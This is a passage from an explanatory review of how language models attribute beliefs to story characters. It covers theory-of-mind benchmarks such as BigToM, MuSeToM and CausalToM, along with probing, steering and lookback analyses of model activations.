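Another possible reason is that reasoning models have become too ready to treat people as mistaken. Claude's reasoning about the chest included the remark that this was a classic false-belief task. De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from Kim and colleagues (2025), who used a reworded version of ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories about moved objects. At its highest effort setting, the reasoning model o3-mini answered 99.5% of false-belief questions correctly but only 28.5% of true-belief questions. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, answered 38.5% of the false-belief questions and 80.5% of the true-belief questions correctly. A model that always answers as if a person who left the room is mistaken will score well on false-belief questions but fail when the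 person has had a chance to find out.

The same set of results includes FANToM, a test built on conversations that some of the characters partly miss. The characters learn things by hearing them, but a solver can keep the same kind of record by noting who was present for each remark. Models still did poorly. The strictest score requires correct answers to every question about a conversation. OpenAI's o1-preview met that standard for 44.4% of conversations, GPT-4o for 11.1%, and Llama 3.3 for none.

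### From a belief to an action

If a system attributes a single belief to Sam, its answers about what she thinks and how she feels should be consistent. GPT-3.5's answers about the transparent bag weren't, which suggests that it used a separate rule for each.

In a larger test, BigToM, Gandhi and colleagues measured the difference between naming a belief and predicting an action. It has 5,000 questions based on 200 short outlines that GPT-4 filled in. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The questions include which milk she believes is in the pitcher and what she will do next.

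A solver can answer both questions from a record of what Noor last saw, if it also knows what she wants. The outlines always change the state of some object, so they don't produce stories about mistaken identity, such as Mitch's confusion about Charly and Samantha. The two questions can still show whether a model uses the information it has.

In stories that didn't state the character's original belief, and with no worked example to follow, GPT-4 named the false beliefs of Noor and the other characters correctly 98% of the time but predicted their actions correctly only 81% of the time. With one worked example, the figures were 99% and 98%. GPT-4 could therefore connect a false belief to the action that would follow from it, but it didn't always do so without an example. Most of the other models Gandhi and colleagues tested predicted actions well only when the character's belief was true.

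These results are from 2023, and newer models probably make the connection more reliably. But any model that can state a user's false belief may still plan as if the user knew the truth, and a test with only belief questions would not detect this.

### From an action back to a belief

BigToM also has stories that leave out whether the character noticed the change, so the solver has to infer this from what the character does.

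Mei, a pearl diver, spots an oyster that looks the right size and age to contain a pearl, and she believes that it does. An octopus opens the oyster, which turns out to be empty, and swims away. Mei then dives to collect the oyster. She must still believe it contains a pearl, since she probably wouldn't dive for it otherwise.

Mei has never seen a pearl in this oyster. She inferred from the oyster's appearance that it holds one, so a record of what she last saw has no entry for the contents. This version states her original belief, which a solver could repeat, but other versions leave the statement out. In the matching true-belief stories, the character does something that makes sense only if she noticed the change, such as swimming off to look for another oyster. A solver that updates beliefs only when the text mentions seeing would get those stories wrong.

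| Who answered | True belief | False belief |
|---|---|---|
| People | 82% | 72% |
| GPT-4, original belief not stated | 86% | 53% |
| GPT-4, original belief stated | 62% | 77% |
| GPT-4 with a worked example of the reasoning, belief not stated | 83% | 75% |
| GPT-4 with a worked example of the reasoning, belief stated | 81% | 85% |

People also found these stories hard, which Gandhi and colleagues explained by uncertainty about whether the character had noticed. Stating the original belief made GPT-4 more likely to choose it, which improved its accuracy when the character's belief was false but reduced it when the belief was true. GPT-4 got both versions of a story right only 40% of the time, whether or not the original belief was stated. The other models generally did worse than guessing, so they were reliably attributing the wrong belief.

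Some of the stories have questionable answers. In one, a monkey nibbles the roses in a flower shop without the florist, Kavya, knowing, and she then starts to arrange them in a bouquet. According to the answer key, she believes they are fresh. But she is holding the damaged roses, so a solver that carefully tracked what she could see would mark them as damaged.

A correct answer doesn't require belief attribution either. The solver can name whichever state of the oyster would make the dive sensible. Butterfill and Apperly's registration already allows a similar inference, from the success of someone's action to where they register an object. Registration deals with locations, so it would need extending to pearls and petals, but the reasoning is the same. The backward stories are therefore a much smaller problem for registration than for the plain record.

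Later scores are higher but hard to compare. Kim and colleagues report 98.0% for GPT-4o and 98.8% for o1 at high effort on a corrected version of BigToM. Each score is an average over the whole benchmark, so it doesn't separately measure how well the model inferred beliefs from actions.

### Belief as a hidden cause

The reasoning in Mei's case has a standard mathematical form, *Bayesian inverse planning*. It treats a belief as an unobserved cause of what someone does, and works backwards from the effect. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used it in *AutoToM*, a program that decides for itself which mental states a question requires. In one version, the probability that someone has belief *b*, given the real state of the world *w* and their action *a*, is

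P(*b* | *w*, *a*) ∝ Σ P(*a* | *b*, *g*) · P(*b* | *b*₀, *v*) · P(*v* | *w*) · P(*b*₀) · P(*g*).

Here *g* is the person's goal, *v* is what they observed and *b*₀ is what they believed before. The sum is over every combination of the three. The first factor is how likely the action is for someone with that belief and goal, and the second is how likely the belief is, given what the person believed before and what they observed.

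Suppose, for illustration, that Mei is equally likely to have noticed the octopus or missed it, and that she dives with probability 0.9 if she thinks there is a pearl and 0.1 if she thinks the oyster is empty. If she dives, the probability that she thinks there is a pearl is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. In AutoToM, GPT-4o suggests the possible beliefs and observations and estimates each probability.

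AutoToM starts with as few mental states as possible and adds more only if the answer remains uncertain. For Kavya's roses, it first used only the state of the roses, what she observed and what she believed. These weren't enough to determine whether she had noticed the damage, and AutoToM gave a probability of 0.5 that she thought the roses were fresh. This was too uncertain for AutoToM to accept, so it added her goal and her action.

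The formula keeps what a person observed separate from what the person believes, while a record has only the observation. The prior belief *b*₀ can also be about something nobody ever saw, such as Mei's pearl. AutoToM therefore shows what a system can do with belief attribution built in, roughly as SymbolicToM did for the record.

| Method, all using GPT-4o | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
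| GPT-4o alone | 77.0% | 82.4% | 44.0% |
| SymbolicToM | 98.6% | not applicable | not applicable |
| AutoToM | 88.3% | 86.9% | 75.5% |

The record-keeping program is better on the moved-object stories it was designed for, but it can't handle the other two tests at all. MMToM-QA, which Chuanyang Jin and colleagues published in 2024, is about the beliefs and goals of a person in a home. The full version combines video with text. The solver has to interpret a long series of actions, the kind of task where treating belief as a cause helped most.

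However, a model can get a score like AutoToM's without an explicit formula. On a text-only version of MMToM-QA, o1 scored 76.5% at high effort without any added program. De Haan and colleagues reprint that result too, along with separate scores for questions about beliefs and goals.

| Model | Belief questions | Goal questions |
|---|---|---|
| o1, high effort | 95.1% | 59.2% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 97.1% | 44.9% |
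| GPT-4o | 74.5% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.5% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 50.0% | 42.9% |

The reasoning models from OpenAI answered nearly all the belief questions correctly but did much worse on goals. The two should be closely connected here, because working out what someone is looking for depends on where they think things are. Walking past the fridge is evidence that a person doesn't want milk, but only if they think there is milk in it. A model that names beliefs well but can't use them to work out goals may not be combining the two, which is the hardest part of belief attribution to imitate with a record of what someone last saw.

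Researchers can also reverse the method and ask which formula best predicts a model's own choices. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. People and language models played an employee choosing whether to work or shirk, while a computer opponent chose whether to inspect. A player can learn which choice is rewarded, keep a tally of what the opponent tends to do, or keep that tally and also consider how the opponent will react to the player's own choices.

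The last of these strategies best fitted the human choices. Sohail and colleagues also report signs of such reasoning in language models, though the models differed widely, and GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to opponents of different sophistication and outperformed people. These games are useful because the lean strategies are fixed formulas that can be compared with the richer one on the same data. But even the richest formula needs only the history of both players' choices, so a good fit doesn't show that a model would recognise a belief from any other source.

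### Evidence that is too weak to change someone's mind

In all the tests so far, a solver could do well by overwriting its record of what a person believes after every relevant hint. Chan, Chung and colleagues (2026) built a test, *MuSeToM*, that penalises this. It has 2,415 written items in which a character with a stated belief tastes, smells, touches, hears or sees something, or notices the position of their own body. The solver has to decide whether this is enough to change the character's mind.

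Another test reuses Noor, the barista from BigToM, who believes that her pitcher contains oat milk when someone has swapped it for almond milk. She should change her mind if she tastes the foam and it tastes like almond, but not if she only notices a carton of almond milk nearby, because the carton doesn't show what is in the pitcher.

A record updated only by sight gives the right answer about the carton but the wrong one about the taste. Letting any sense update the record fixes this, provided that the solver knows what almond milk tastes like. Other items are harder to fit into a record. In one, Paxton thinks Hadley dislikes a certain hat. Just before throwing the hat out, Hadley says fondly that it was once a favourite, and Paxton overhears. Paxton could not have seen whether Hadley likes the hat, and the remark is compatible with Hadley disliking it now. The official answer is that Paxton's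 belief stays the same.

The cue is strong enough to change the belief in 1,012 items, relevant but too weak in 477, and irrelevant in the other 926. A solver that always answered "no change" would score 58%. Four of the 18 models scored below that, including GPT-3.5 at 45%. The best model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 86%, while a majority vote of three graduate students scored 94%. The models were less accurate when they also had to choose what the character now believes. Kimi-K2-Thinking did best on that question with 75%, and the students again scored 94%. GPT-4o was the newest closed model tested, so the best systems of 2026 may do considerably better.

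The models usually recognised strong cues, but they also treated many weak ones as sufficient, which accounted for most of their mistakes. Even MiniMax-M2.5 was 46 percentage points better at accepting strong cues than at rejecting weak ones. When the models had to choose what the character would believe after a weak cue, they chose the new belief 49% of the time and answered that the character would be uncertain 26% of the time. Chan and colleagues count the "uncertain" answer as an error, though it is arguably a reasonable response to a weak cue.

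Chan and colleagues accept that people differ in how much evidence they need, and present their answers as a shared standard rather than a prediction of what each individual would think. Disagreement about that standard doesn't explain most of the errors. In 330 of the 477 items with weak cues, all three annotators independently judged that the belief shouldn't change. The models still predicted a change in 43% of those items, compared with 59% of the items where one annotator disagreed.

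A stricter comparison used pairs of items with the same story, belief, event and sense that differed only in whether the cue was strong or weak. On average, the models got both items right in 27% of the pairs, about what guessing would give.

This pattern resembles GPT-3.5's mistakes in the popcorn test, where it changed Sam's belief to match a label even when she couldn't read it. A rule that overwrites someone's entry with whatever the latest cue suggests would explain both. But it can't fully explain the better models' answers, because they also used the rest of the story. When Chan and colleagues removed the story and the original belief and left only the cue, MiniMax-M2.5's accuracy at detecting a change fell by 30 percentage points, to about 56%.

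## How language models look up what a character knows

A model's mistakes suggest which rules it follows, and researchers can look for those rules in its activations. The first such studies trained probes to test whether the activations encode what a character believes.

### Reading a character's belief with a probe

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used BigToM stories like the one about Noor, the barista whose coworker swaps her oat milk for almond milk. They gave Mistral-7B, a small open model, each story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and saved the activations at the last word. Each statement had two labels, one for whether it was true and one for whether the character would think so. If Noor didn't see the swap, the statement about oat milk is false, but she would think it was true.

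They trained separate probes for each of the model's *attention heads*, the components that bring information from earlier words to later ones. Probes on many heads could tell whether the statement was true. On most heads, probes did no better than chance at telling whether Noor would accept it, but on some heads in the middle layers they were right more than 80% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues then tried *steering*, which means adding a vector to a model's activations while it answers. They took the direction that their probes associated with false statements the character believes, and added it to the most informative heads. The table shows the results for questions about what characters believe, including results for a second model, DeepSeek-7B.

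| Model | False belief | True belief | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33% | 95% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 66% | 85% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 47% | 73% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 74% | 63% | 38% |

Adding a random direction made little difference. Mistral got both versions right much more often with steering, so it didn't just start naming the old state every time. DeepSeek did better on false beliefs but worse on true ones, and it got both versions right about as often as before. Steering may mostly have made DeepSeek more likely to answer as if the character were mistaken.

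In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained similar probes on 12 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The probes generally read characters' beliefs more accurately from larger models. When the researchers shuffled the labels, accuracy fell to chance, so the probes weren't simply fitting whatever labels they were given.

However, the character's belief was harder to read when the statement was preceded by ten random tokens or an unrelated statement from another story. Even specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story generally lowered accuracy, although the researchers had expected it to help. Probes for what was really true stayed at about 95% accuracy or higher. Random tokens shouldn't affect a clean record of what Noor last saw or a clean representation of her belief, so neither account easily explains this result.

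Bortoletto and colleagues also found a more effective way to steer. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect completions of a story, and added it to the activations while the model answered. In stories where the solver has to infer a belief from an action, this raised how often one Llama 2 model got both versions right from 31% to 87%. However, this difference might represent correct answers in general. Steering also improved the models' answers to control stories in which the event changed nothing relevant, which fits that explanation.

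### Why the probe can't tell a belief from a record

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats Zhu and colleagues' results as a sign that models can recognize that someone else's belief differs from their own. The evidence doesn't establish this. If a probe run on the Sally story linked Sally to the basket, it could be detecting where she last saw the marble rather than where she believes it is.

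More training stories of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish what Noor believes from what she last observed. Whether or not she saw the swap, she believes the pitcher holds the milk she last observed in it. Relabelling every statement by what she last observed, instead of what she believes, would therefore give the same labels, and training on them would produce the same probe with the same accuracy.

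Steering could likewise be changing either a record of what the character last saw or a belief the model attributes to the character. Zhu and colleagues also checked which words in the story most affected the activations along their steering direction. Those words described what the character wanted and first did, the event that changed the situation, and whether the character noticed it. A system would need most of this information even if it only kept such a record.

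### One story, step by step

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) went beyond probing and traced the whole process by which a model gets from a story to an answer. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

The researchers wrote a set of very simple stories called CausalToM. In one, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. When asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, a model should answer "beer". When asked what he believes the cup contains, it should answer "unknown", because nothing indicates that he saw Carla fill it.

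Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which answered 95% of such questions correctly. Each experiment applied interchange interventions at every layer to 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model could answer.

The researchers found that the model repeatedly used a procedure they call a *lookback*, which works rather like a cloakroom. The attendant tears a numbered ticket in half, pins one half to a coat and gives the other to its owner, then later uses the owner's half to find the coat. The half on the coat corresponds to the *address*, the owner's half to the *pointer*, and the coat to the *payload*, which is the information the model retrieves.

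Attention heads match pointers to addresses. A head computes a list of numbers called a query, *q*, at the current word and another called a key, *k*, at each earlier word. It weights each earlier word in proportion to exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*), where *d* is the length of each list. A pointer produces a query that closely matches the key produced by its address, so the head draws information mainly from the word with that address.

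For Bob and the bottle, the procedure has four steps.

1. The model gives each character, container and drink an *ordering identifier*, which marks whether it came first or second of its kind. Bob is the first character, the bottle is the first container and beer is the first drink.
2. At the word "beer", the model brings together the identifiers for Bob, the bottle and beer. This is the *character-object-state triple*. It forms another at "coffee" for Carla, the cup and coffee.
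3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, so the model copies "first character" and "first container" to the last position before the answer. These match the identifiers at "beer", and the model retrieves "first drink". This is the *binding lookback*.
4. The model uses "first drink" as a new pointer, returns to the word "beer" and retrieves the word itself. This is the *answer lookback*.

A question about Bob and the cup gives the pair "first character, second container", which matches neither triple. The table shows where the interventions located each piece of information.

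| Information | Position in the text | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers of characters and containers | their names in the story | 20–34 |
| The triple | the name of the drink | 33–38 |
| Identifier of the drink that answers the question | last position before the answer | 34–52 |
| The drink itself | last position before the answer | after 56 |

### An answer from neither story

The strongest evidence for ordering identifiers comes from an intervention that makes the model give an answer that is wrong for both stories involved.

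In the original story, Bob fills the bottle with beer and then Carla fills the cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". In the second story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with another new drink. Asked the same question, the model answers "tea".

The researchers ran the model on the original story again, but replaced the activations at the last position before the answer with those from the second story. The model's answer depends on what those activations contain.

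| What the activations contain | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that determines the answer | coffee |
| The name of the drink | tea |
| "First drink" | beer |

When Prakash and colleagues swapped the activations at any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently answered "beer". The model had received "first drink" from the second story and looked it up in the original one. Copying the second story's answer or keeping the original answer would have produced a different word. "Beer" also doesn't make sense as Carla's belief, since nothing in the story suggests that she saw what Bob put in the bottle. After layer 56, the same swap produced "tea" in all 80 cases, because by then the model had already retrieved the word.

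Another experiment tested whether the address and the pointer come from the same source. The researchers replaced the activations at the names of the characters and containers with those from a story that mentioned them in the opposite order. This alone did not reliably change the answer, as expected if the address and the pointer changed together and still matched. But when the researchers also kept the activations at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the model named the other drink.

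*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* cautions that researchers who search for a part of the activations that passes a swapping test may find one that isn't the model's own mechanism. That is less of a concern here, because Prakash and colleagues got the same pattern whether they replaced all the activations at a position or only a selected part.

### When one character can see another

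Some CausalToM stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his. Bob should now know that the cup contains coffee. But he didn't fill the cup, so the combination of Bob and the cup still matches neither triple.

Prakash and colleagues propose that the model handles this with a third lookback, the *visibility lookback*. When the model processes the sentence describing who can see whom, it forms an identifier for that relationship. It leaves one copy at that sentence as an address and carries another forward as a pointer. When it processes the question, it uses the pointer to retrieve information about the character Bob could see.

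To test this, they paired a story in which a character couldn't see the other's actions with one in which the character could. Swapping the activations at the visibility sentence changed the answer from "unknown" to the correct drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Swapping those at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. Between layers 23 and 31, neither swap worked alone, presumably because each left the model with an address from one story and a pointer from the other. Swapping both sets of activations worked from layer 10 onwards.

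The researchers haven't established what the model retrieves in this lookback. Their best guess is the identifier of Carla, the character Bob observed, which would let the model answer the question about Bob by looking up Carla's triple. When they blocked attention to earlier sentences while the model processed the second visibility sentence, the interventions worked less well, which suggests the model needs information from those earlier sentences. But with only two characters, "Bob knows what Carla knows" is hard to distinguish from "Bob knows everything".

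If the model does look up Carla's triple, it treats what she did as what Bob knows. That works in CausalToM, but it could fail if Bob watched her pour from a jug he wrongly thought contained tea. His belief would then depend on what he thought was in the jug, which Carla's triple doesn't include.

### Larger stories and other models

Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same lookbacks, again with 80 cases per experiment. Many other models did the task too poorly for the researchers to study their method. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, answered 72% of the questions correctly without visibility sentences and 31% with them.

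When the story had a third character, container and drink, the three successful models could still answer correctly if the characters couldn't see one another, and in Qwen the researchers again found the binding and answer lookbacks. But none of the models was consistently correct when the story said who could see whom. A program like SymbolicToM could handle a third character by following the same rule to decide whose record to update. The models' way of using visibility therefore seems less general than such a program's.

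### How close the triple is to a belief

The link between Bob, the bottle and beer resembles Perner and Ruffman's agent-object-location association, with a drink in place of a location. The link doesn't mark the drink as something Bob believes is in the bottle. Bob, the bottle and the beer also appear in the same sentence, so the model could connect them without representing anything about what Bob sees or thinks.

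The prompt encourages this too. Under its instructions, characters form beliefs only by doing something themselves or observing it, and the model should answer "unknown" when a character has no belief about a container. This effectively defines belief as a record of what someone did or saw. A model that followed the instructions exactly would have to ignore anything Bob heard from a colleague or worked out for himself.

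No character in the stories has a false belief. Someone fills each container once, and nobody changes the contents afterwards, so Bob either knows what is in a container or doesn't. Awareness relations, which Martin and Santos proposed for monkeys, can't represent false beliefs but would be enough to answer every question. Prakash and colleagues say their work explains how models handle partial knowledge and false beliefs, but the CausalToM experiments support only the claim about partial knowledge.

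Their evidence about false beliefs comes from an appendix, where they tried some of the interventions on BigToM, whose characters, such as Noor, can have outdated beliefs. In one experiment, the right answer for the original story was "almond milk", the second of the two states mentioned. The researchers replaced the activations at the last position with those from a story about something else, in which the first state was the right answer. The model then answered "oat milk", the first state in the original story. The replacement had this effect between layers 33 and 51, almost the same range as in CausalToM.

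They also swapped activations between stories where the character noticed the change and stories where the character didn't. The results followed the pattern of the visibility lookback, so Llama-3-70B seems able to use lookbacks to retrieve an outdated state as well as a current one.

Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. BigToM's stories don't allow all the changes that the CausalToM experiments needed, and the appendix doesn't test whether the model forms a triple for Noor, the pitcher and the milk. The model also stored the same kind of information in different parts of its activations for the two sets of stories, so it may have learned several similar procedures rather than a single general one. It could also answer correctly about Noor with a simple rule, choosing the first state if she missed the change and the second if she noticed it.

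The lookbacks suggest that a model could answer correctly about Sean's book with something even simpler than a last-observation record. When Sean puts the book in the box, the model could create a triple for Sean, the book and the box. When Anna moves it to the basket, the model could create another for Anna, the book and the basket. A question about Sean and the book would match the first triple and give "box", without using the fact that he left the room. If Sean had watched Anna move the book, the model would also need something like the visibility lookback to answer "basket". This is only a possibility, because CausalToM has no story in which two people put the same object in different places.

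### Storing a record and recovering it

SymbolicToM updates its records as the story goes on, so Sean's entry for the book is already "box" when he leaves the room. A model that uses lookbacks does only part of this work while it processes the story. In Bob's case, it leaves labels next to "beer" that connect the drink to Bob and the bottle, but it doesn't compile a separate list of everything Bob knows. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is useful because the model processes the story without access to later questions. It can label information that might matter and retrieve it when a question requires it.

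A model therefore needn't store anything when Sean leaves. When it reaches the question, it could look back at the earlier sentences to find the place. Both approaches can give identical answers, so a system can either keep a last-observation record or recover it later. Steele, Wen and Han, whose work on the shared value slot also used simple stories about what characters saw, likewise describe the model as returning to the context for the value when a question requires it.

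*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) provides newer evidence from Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, using questions about beliefs about beliefs, such as where Alice thinks Bob thinks something is. When the researchers blocked the models' access to the paragraph describing the event that determined the correct answer, the natural logarithm of that answer's probability fell by 12 to 17. A fall of 12 makes the answer about 160,000 times less likely. Blocking paragraphs that mattered only to intermediate steps had much smaller effects.

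We would expect this if the models return to the relevant paragraph instead of relying on a separate entry for each character. It doesn't rule out such entries, since preventing later text from drawing on a paragraph would also stop a model from copying information from that paragraph into them.

The models' errors also look like failed retrieval. On questions with four levels of belief, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a version of the question with fewer levels. In most of these errors, the paragraph that answered that version had the largest effect on the model's answer. The models had apparently used evidence about the wrong person's perspective.

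A method called HOPTRACE has the model turn the story into a written record of each perspective, and a separate program then works through the levels of the question one by one. On questions designed to resist shortcuts, this raised accuracy from about 10% to 58% for Gemma and to 31% for Qwen.

Whether a model stores or recovers this information doesn't settle whether it attributes beliefs. A system could work out a belief only when asked about it, and people may often do the same. But the difference affects where researchers should look for the information. If a model recovers it from the text, they may find no entry for Sean at the point where he leaves, even though the model later answers correctly.

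An AI assistant that works out what a user knows by looking back through the conversation can do so only while the relevant messages are available. If the software drops the message in which the user learned that a meeting had been rescheduled, the assistant may treat the user as if they still expected it at the old time.

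## Whether stated and inferred beliefs share one internal representation

In the lookback experiments, characters learned things only by doing or watching them. But a writer can also state a character's belief directly, as in "Anna believes the cup is blue", without specifying whether she saw the cup, heard about it or guessed. A record of what each character last observed would have no entry for Anna, because the sentence doesn't describe an observation. If a model can still answer what colour Anna thinks the cup is, it must be using something other than that record.

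A model might keep a record of what characters saw, and use an unrelated method, repeating the text, when the text states a character's belief. Or it might represent stated and inferred beliefs in the same way, which is closer to belief attribution. Steele, Wen and Han investigated this in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, a preprint from July 2026. They looked for the part of a model's activations that controls its answers about stated beliefs, then tested whether the same part controls its answers about inferred ones.

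### Three stories about a cup

The study's main stories are all about the colour of an object, and the model answers by completing a sentence. The names, objects and colours vary.

| Type of story | What the model reads | Sentence to complete | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred belief | Anna paints the cup blue and Ben paints it red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben. | Carol thinks the cup is | blue |
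| Stated belief | Anna believes the cup is blue. | Anna thinks the cup is | blue |
| Belief and reality | Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality it is red. | Anna thinks the cup is | blue |
| Belief and reality | the same | In fact the cup is | red |

In the inferred-belief stories, the painter Carol sees comes last only half the time, so a model can't pass by naming the last colour mentioned. Smaller models often did something like that. Qwen2.5-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, answered 87% of these questions correctly, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points depending on which painter came last. In three model families, the 7-billion-parameter models did well with either order, so the researchers studied the activations of models of that size and larger.

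The stated-belief stories mention only one colour, so a model can pass by repeating it. In the same study, on a harder task about what one character thinks another thinks, a 3B model scored 94% when the text mentioned one colour and 28% when it mentioned two. We therefore learn very little from correct answers about Anna's stated belief until we know how the model produces them.

### Swapping a small part of the activations

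An ordinary interchange intervention can replace everything the model represents at a word. Steele, Wen and Han used a more selective method called *distributed alignment search*. It treats the activations at one word as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and searches for a *subspace*, made up of a few directions in that space, that controls the answer.

1. Run the model on a story in which Anna believes the cup is blue, and on a donor story with the colour red.
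2. Pick eight directions. Replace the first story's activations along those directions with the donor's, and leave everything else alone.
3. See how far the answer moves from "blue" towards "red".
4. Adjust the directions to increase this effect, and repeat with many pairs of stories. The model itself stays the same throughout.
5. Test the final directions on new pairs.

If *h* is the list of activations in the first story, *h*ᵈ is the donor's list, and the columns of the matrix *R* are the eight directions (perpendicular to one another and of length one), the swap replaces *h* with

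*h*′ = *h* + *RR*ᵀ(*h*ᵈ − *h*).

The researchers trained one subspace on stated beliefs and another on inferred beliefs. Each gave full control over answers about its own kind of belief, while random subspaces had no effect. They then tried each subspace on the other kind of story and measured *transfer*, the share of its usual effect that it kept. A transfer of 0 means the subspace did no better than a random one, and 1 means it worked as well as on the stories it was trained on.

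In base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, transfer ranged from 0.74 to 0.97. In two of the Qwen models, transfer differed substantially between the two directions.

| Model | Stated subspace on inferred beliefs | Inferred subspace on stated beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (base) | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.47 | 0.89 |

Steele, Wen and Han suggest that instruction training makes a model better at inferring beliefs from what characters can see, and that this adds something to its representation of inferred beliefs that its representation of stated beliefs lacks. A subspace trained on stated beliefs would then miss the added part. However, an instruction-trained version of OLMo 2 showed nearly equal transfer in both directions between stated and inferred beliefs, so this can't be a general effect of instruction training.

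Of the two subspaces' eight directions, only about three lined up, and those only partly. The study used four colours, and telling four colours apart takes at most three directions, so the shared part may contain little more than which colour it is.

### Changing what the character sees

Inferred beliefs, unlike stated ones, should depend on what a character saw. The researchers tested this by changing which painter Carol sees, without intervening on the model's activations. The belief the model attributes to her should change from the first painter's colour to the second's. It did in 99% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, 98.5% for Qwen2.5-14B and 99.5% for Mistral-7B, with 200 stories per model.

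For stated beliefs, the researchers added a sentence about who could see whom. The answer stayed the same every time in both Qwen models and 95% of the time in Mistral. The contrast with inferred beliefs fits the idea that models work out Carol's belief from her observations but take Anna's from the text. However, a model that just repeats the only colour in a stated-belief story would also keep its answer, so the stated-belief half of the test is much less informative than the inferred-belief half.

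The researchers think that inferred beliefs reach the shared representation through the kind of lookback that Prakash and colleagues described, but they didn't trace this process themselves. They acknowledge in their summary of the study that changing the story shows that the answer depends on visibility, but not which attention heads cause this.

A third test put the two sources in conflict. Each text stated a character's belief about an object's colour, then described someone painting the object a different colour. The researchers gave 80 such items to gpt-4o-mini, a small closed model whose activations they couldn't inspect. The table uses blue for the stated colour and red for the new paint.

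| What happens after the text says Anna believes the cup is blue | Model's usual answer | How often |
|---|---|---|
| She sees someone paint it red | red | 91% |
| Someone paints it red without her seeing | blue | 84% |
| She sees someone paint it red, and the text then repeats that she believes it is blue | blue | 100% |

A model that always named the last colour mentioned would answer "red" in the second case. A model that always used what Anna saw over what the text said about her would answer "red" in the third. A record of only what Anna last saw would also fail, because it has no entry in the second case and the wrong one in the third.

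The results do fit a record with one extra rule, which overwrites Anna's entry whenever the text states her belief. The answer then depends on the latest information about her, whether that is a statement of her belief or something she saw. Even this small addition makes the entry more than a memory of what Anna saw. Steele, Wen and Han haven't repeated this test on an open model, so they can't say whether the two sources compete for the same part of the activations.

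### The value slot

A representation shared by stated and inferred beliefs might still be specific to belief. It could mark "blue" as the colour Anna thinks the cup is, rather than its actual colour. The stories that include both a belief and the reality test this, because the question of what colour Anna thinks the cup is has a different answer from the question of what colour it is.

Without examples, the base models tended to name the most recent colour when asked about reality in these stories, so the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt. The examples were worded differently from the test stories so that the models wouldn't learn which kind of sentence to copy. Every model used for this part could then distinguish belief from reality.

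A subspace trained to change answers about Anna's belief was almost as effective at changing answers about the real colour. A subspace trained on reality questions also transferred to belief questions.

| Base model | Transfer between belief and reality |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.89 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.87 |

Random subspaces scored about 0.03. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also tried five layers, from a quarter to three quarters of the way through the model, and found transfer between 0.80 and 0.97. In the 14B model, transfer was 0.94 when they replaced the colours with materials.

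They call this subspace the *value slot*. It holds an attributed value, such as "blue", and the part that controls the answer doesn't distinguish a value that somebody believes from one that is real. Something elsewhere must therefore make the model answer "blue" about Anna and "red" about the world.

### The router

The researchers found it at the last word of the question. Suppose the model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue and that it is really red. If the model must then complete "The cup is", with no mention of Anna, it usually answers "red". The researchers replaced a small part of the activations at the last word with the same part from a donor question. The donor question came from a story about a different object with a different colour, and asked about somebody's belief, for example that a door is green.

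After the swap, the model answered "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be. If the swapped part carried the donor's colour, the model would have answered "green". The swap therefore changed which of the cup's two colours the model gave. The reverse swap, with a donor question about reality, changed answers from the believed colour to the real one. Both swaps worked in every test case, and the model never answered with the donor's colour.

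The researchers call the part that makes this selection the *router*. There are two routers, one for belief and one for reality, and they point in nearly perpendicular directions. When the researchers swapped the two, each had little of the proper router's effect. The fraction was at most 0.16 in Qwen2.5-14B, 0.01 in OLMo-2-7B and zero in Mistral-7B. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it reached 0.20, though the paper elsewhere gives a maximum of 0.28. All of these are below the 0.30 limit that the researchers set before running the tests on Mistral and OLMo.

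A router, like any subspace found with swapping tests, may not be part of the model's own mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this can happen. A subspace can combine two directions, where the first varies with the information of interest but doesn't affect the answer, and the second could affect the answer but is normally inactive. Swapping along the combination activates the second direction, so the answer changes through a route the model doesn't normally use.

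Steele, Wen and Han therefore also removed each router from the activations in an ordinary run, with no donor story. If the model doesn't normally use the router, removing it should make little difference.

| Model and question | Correct before | Correct after removing the matching router |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, belief | 96% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B, reality | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, belief | 60% | 0% |
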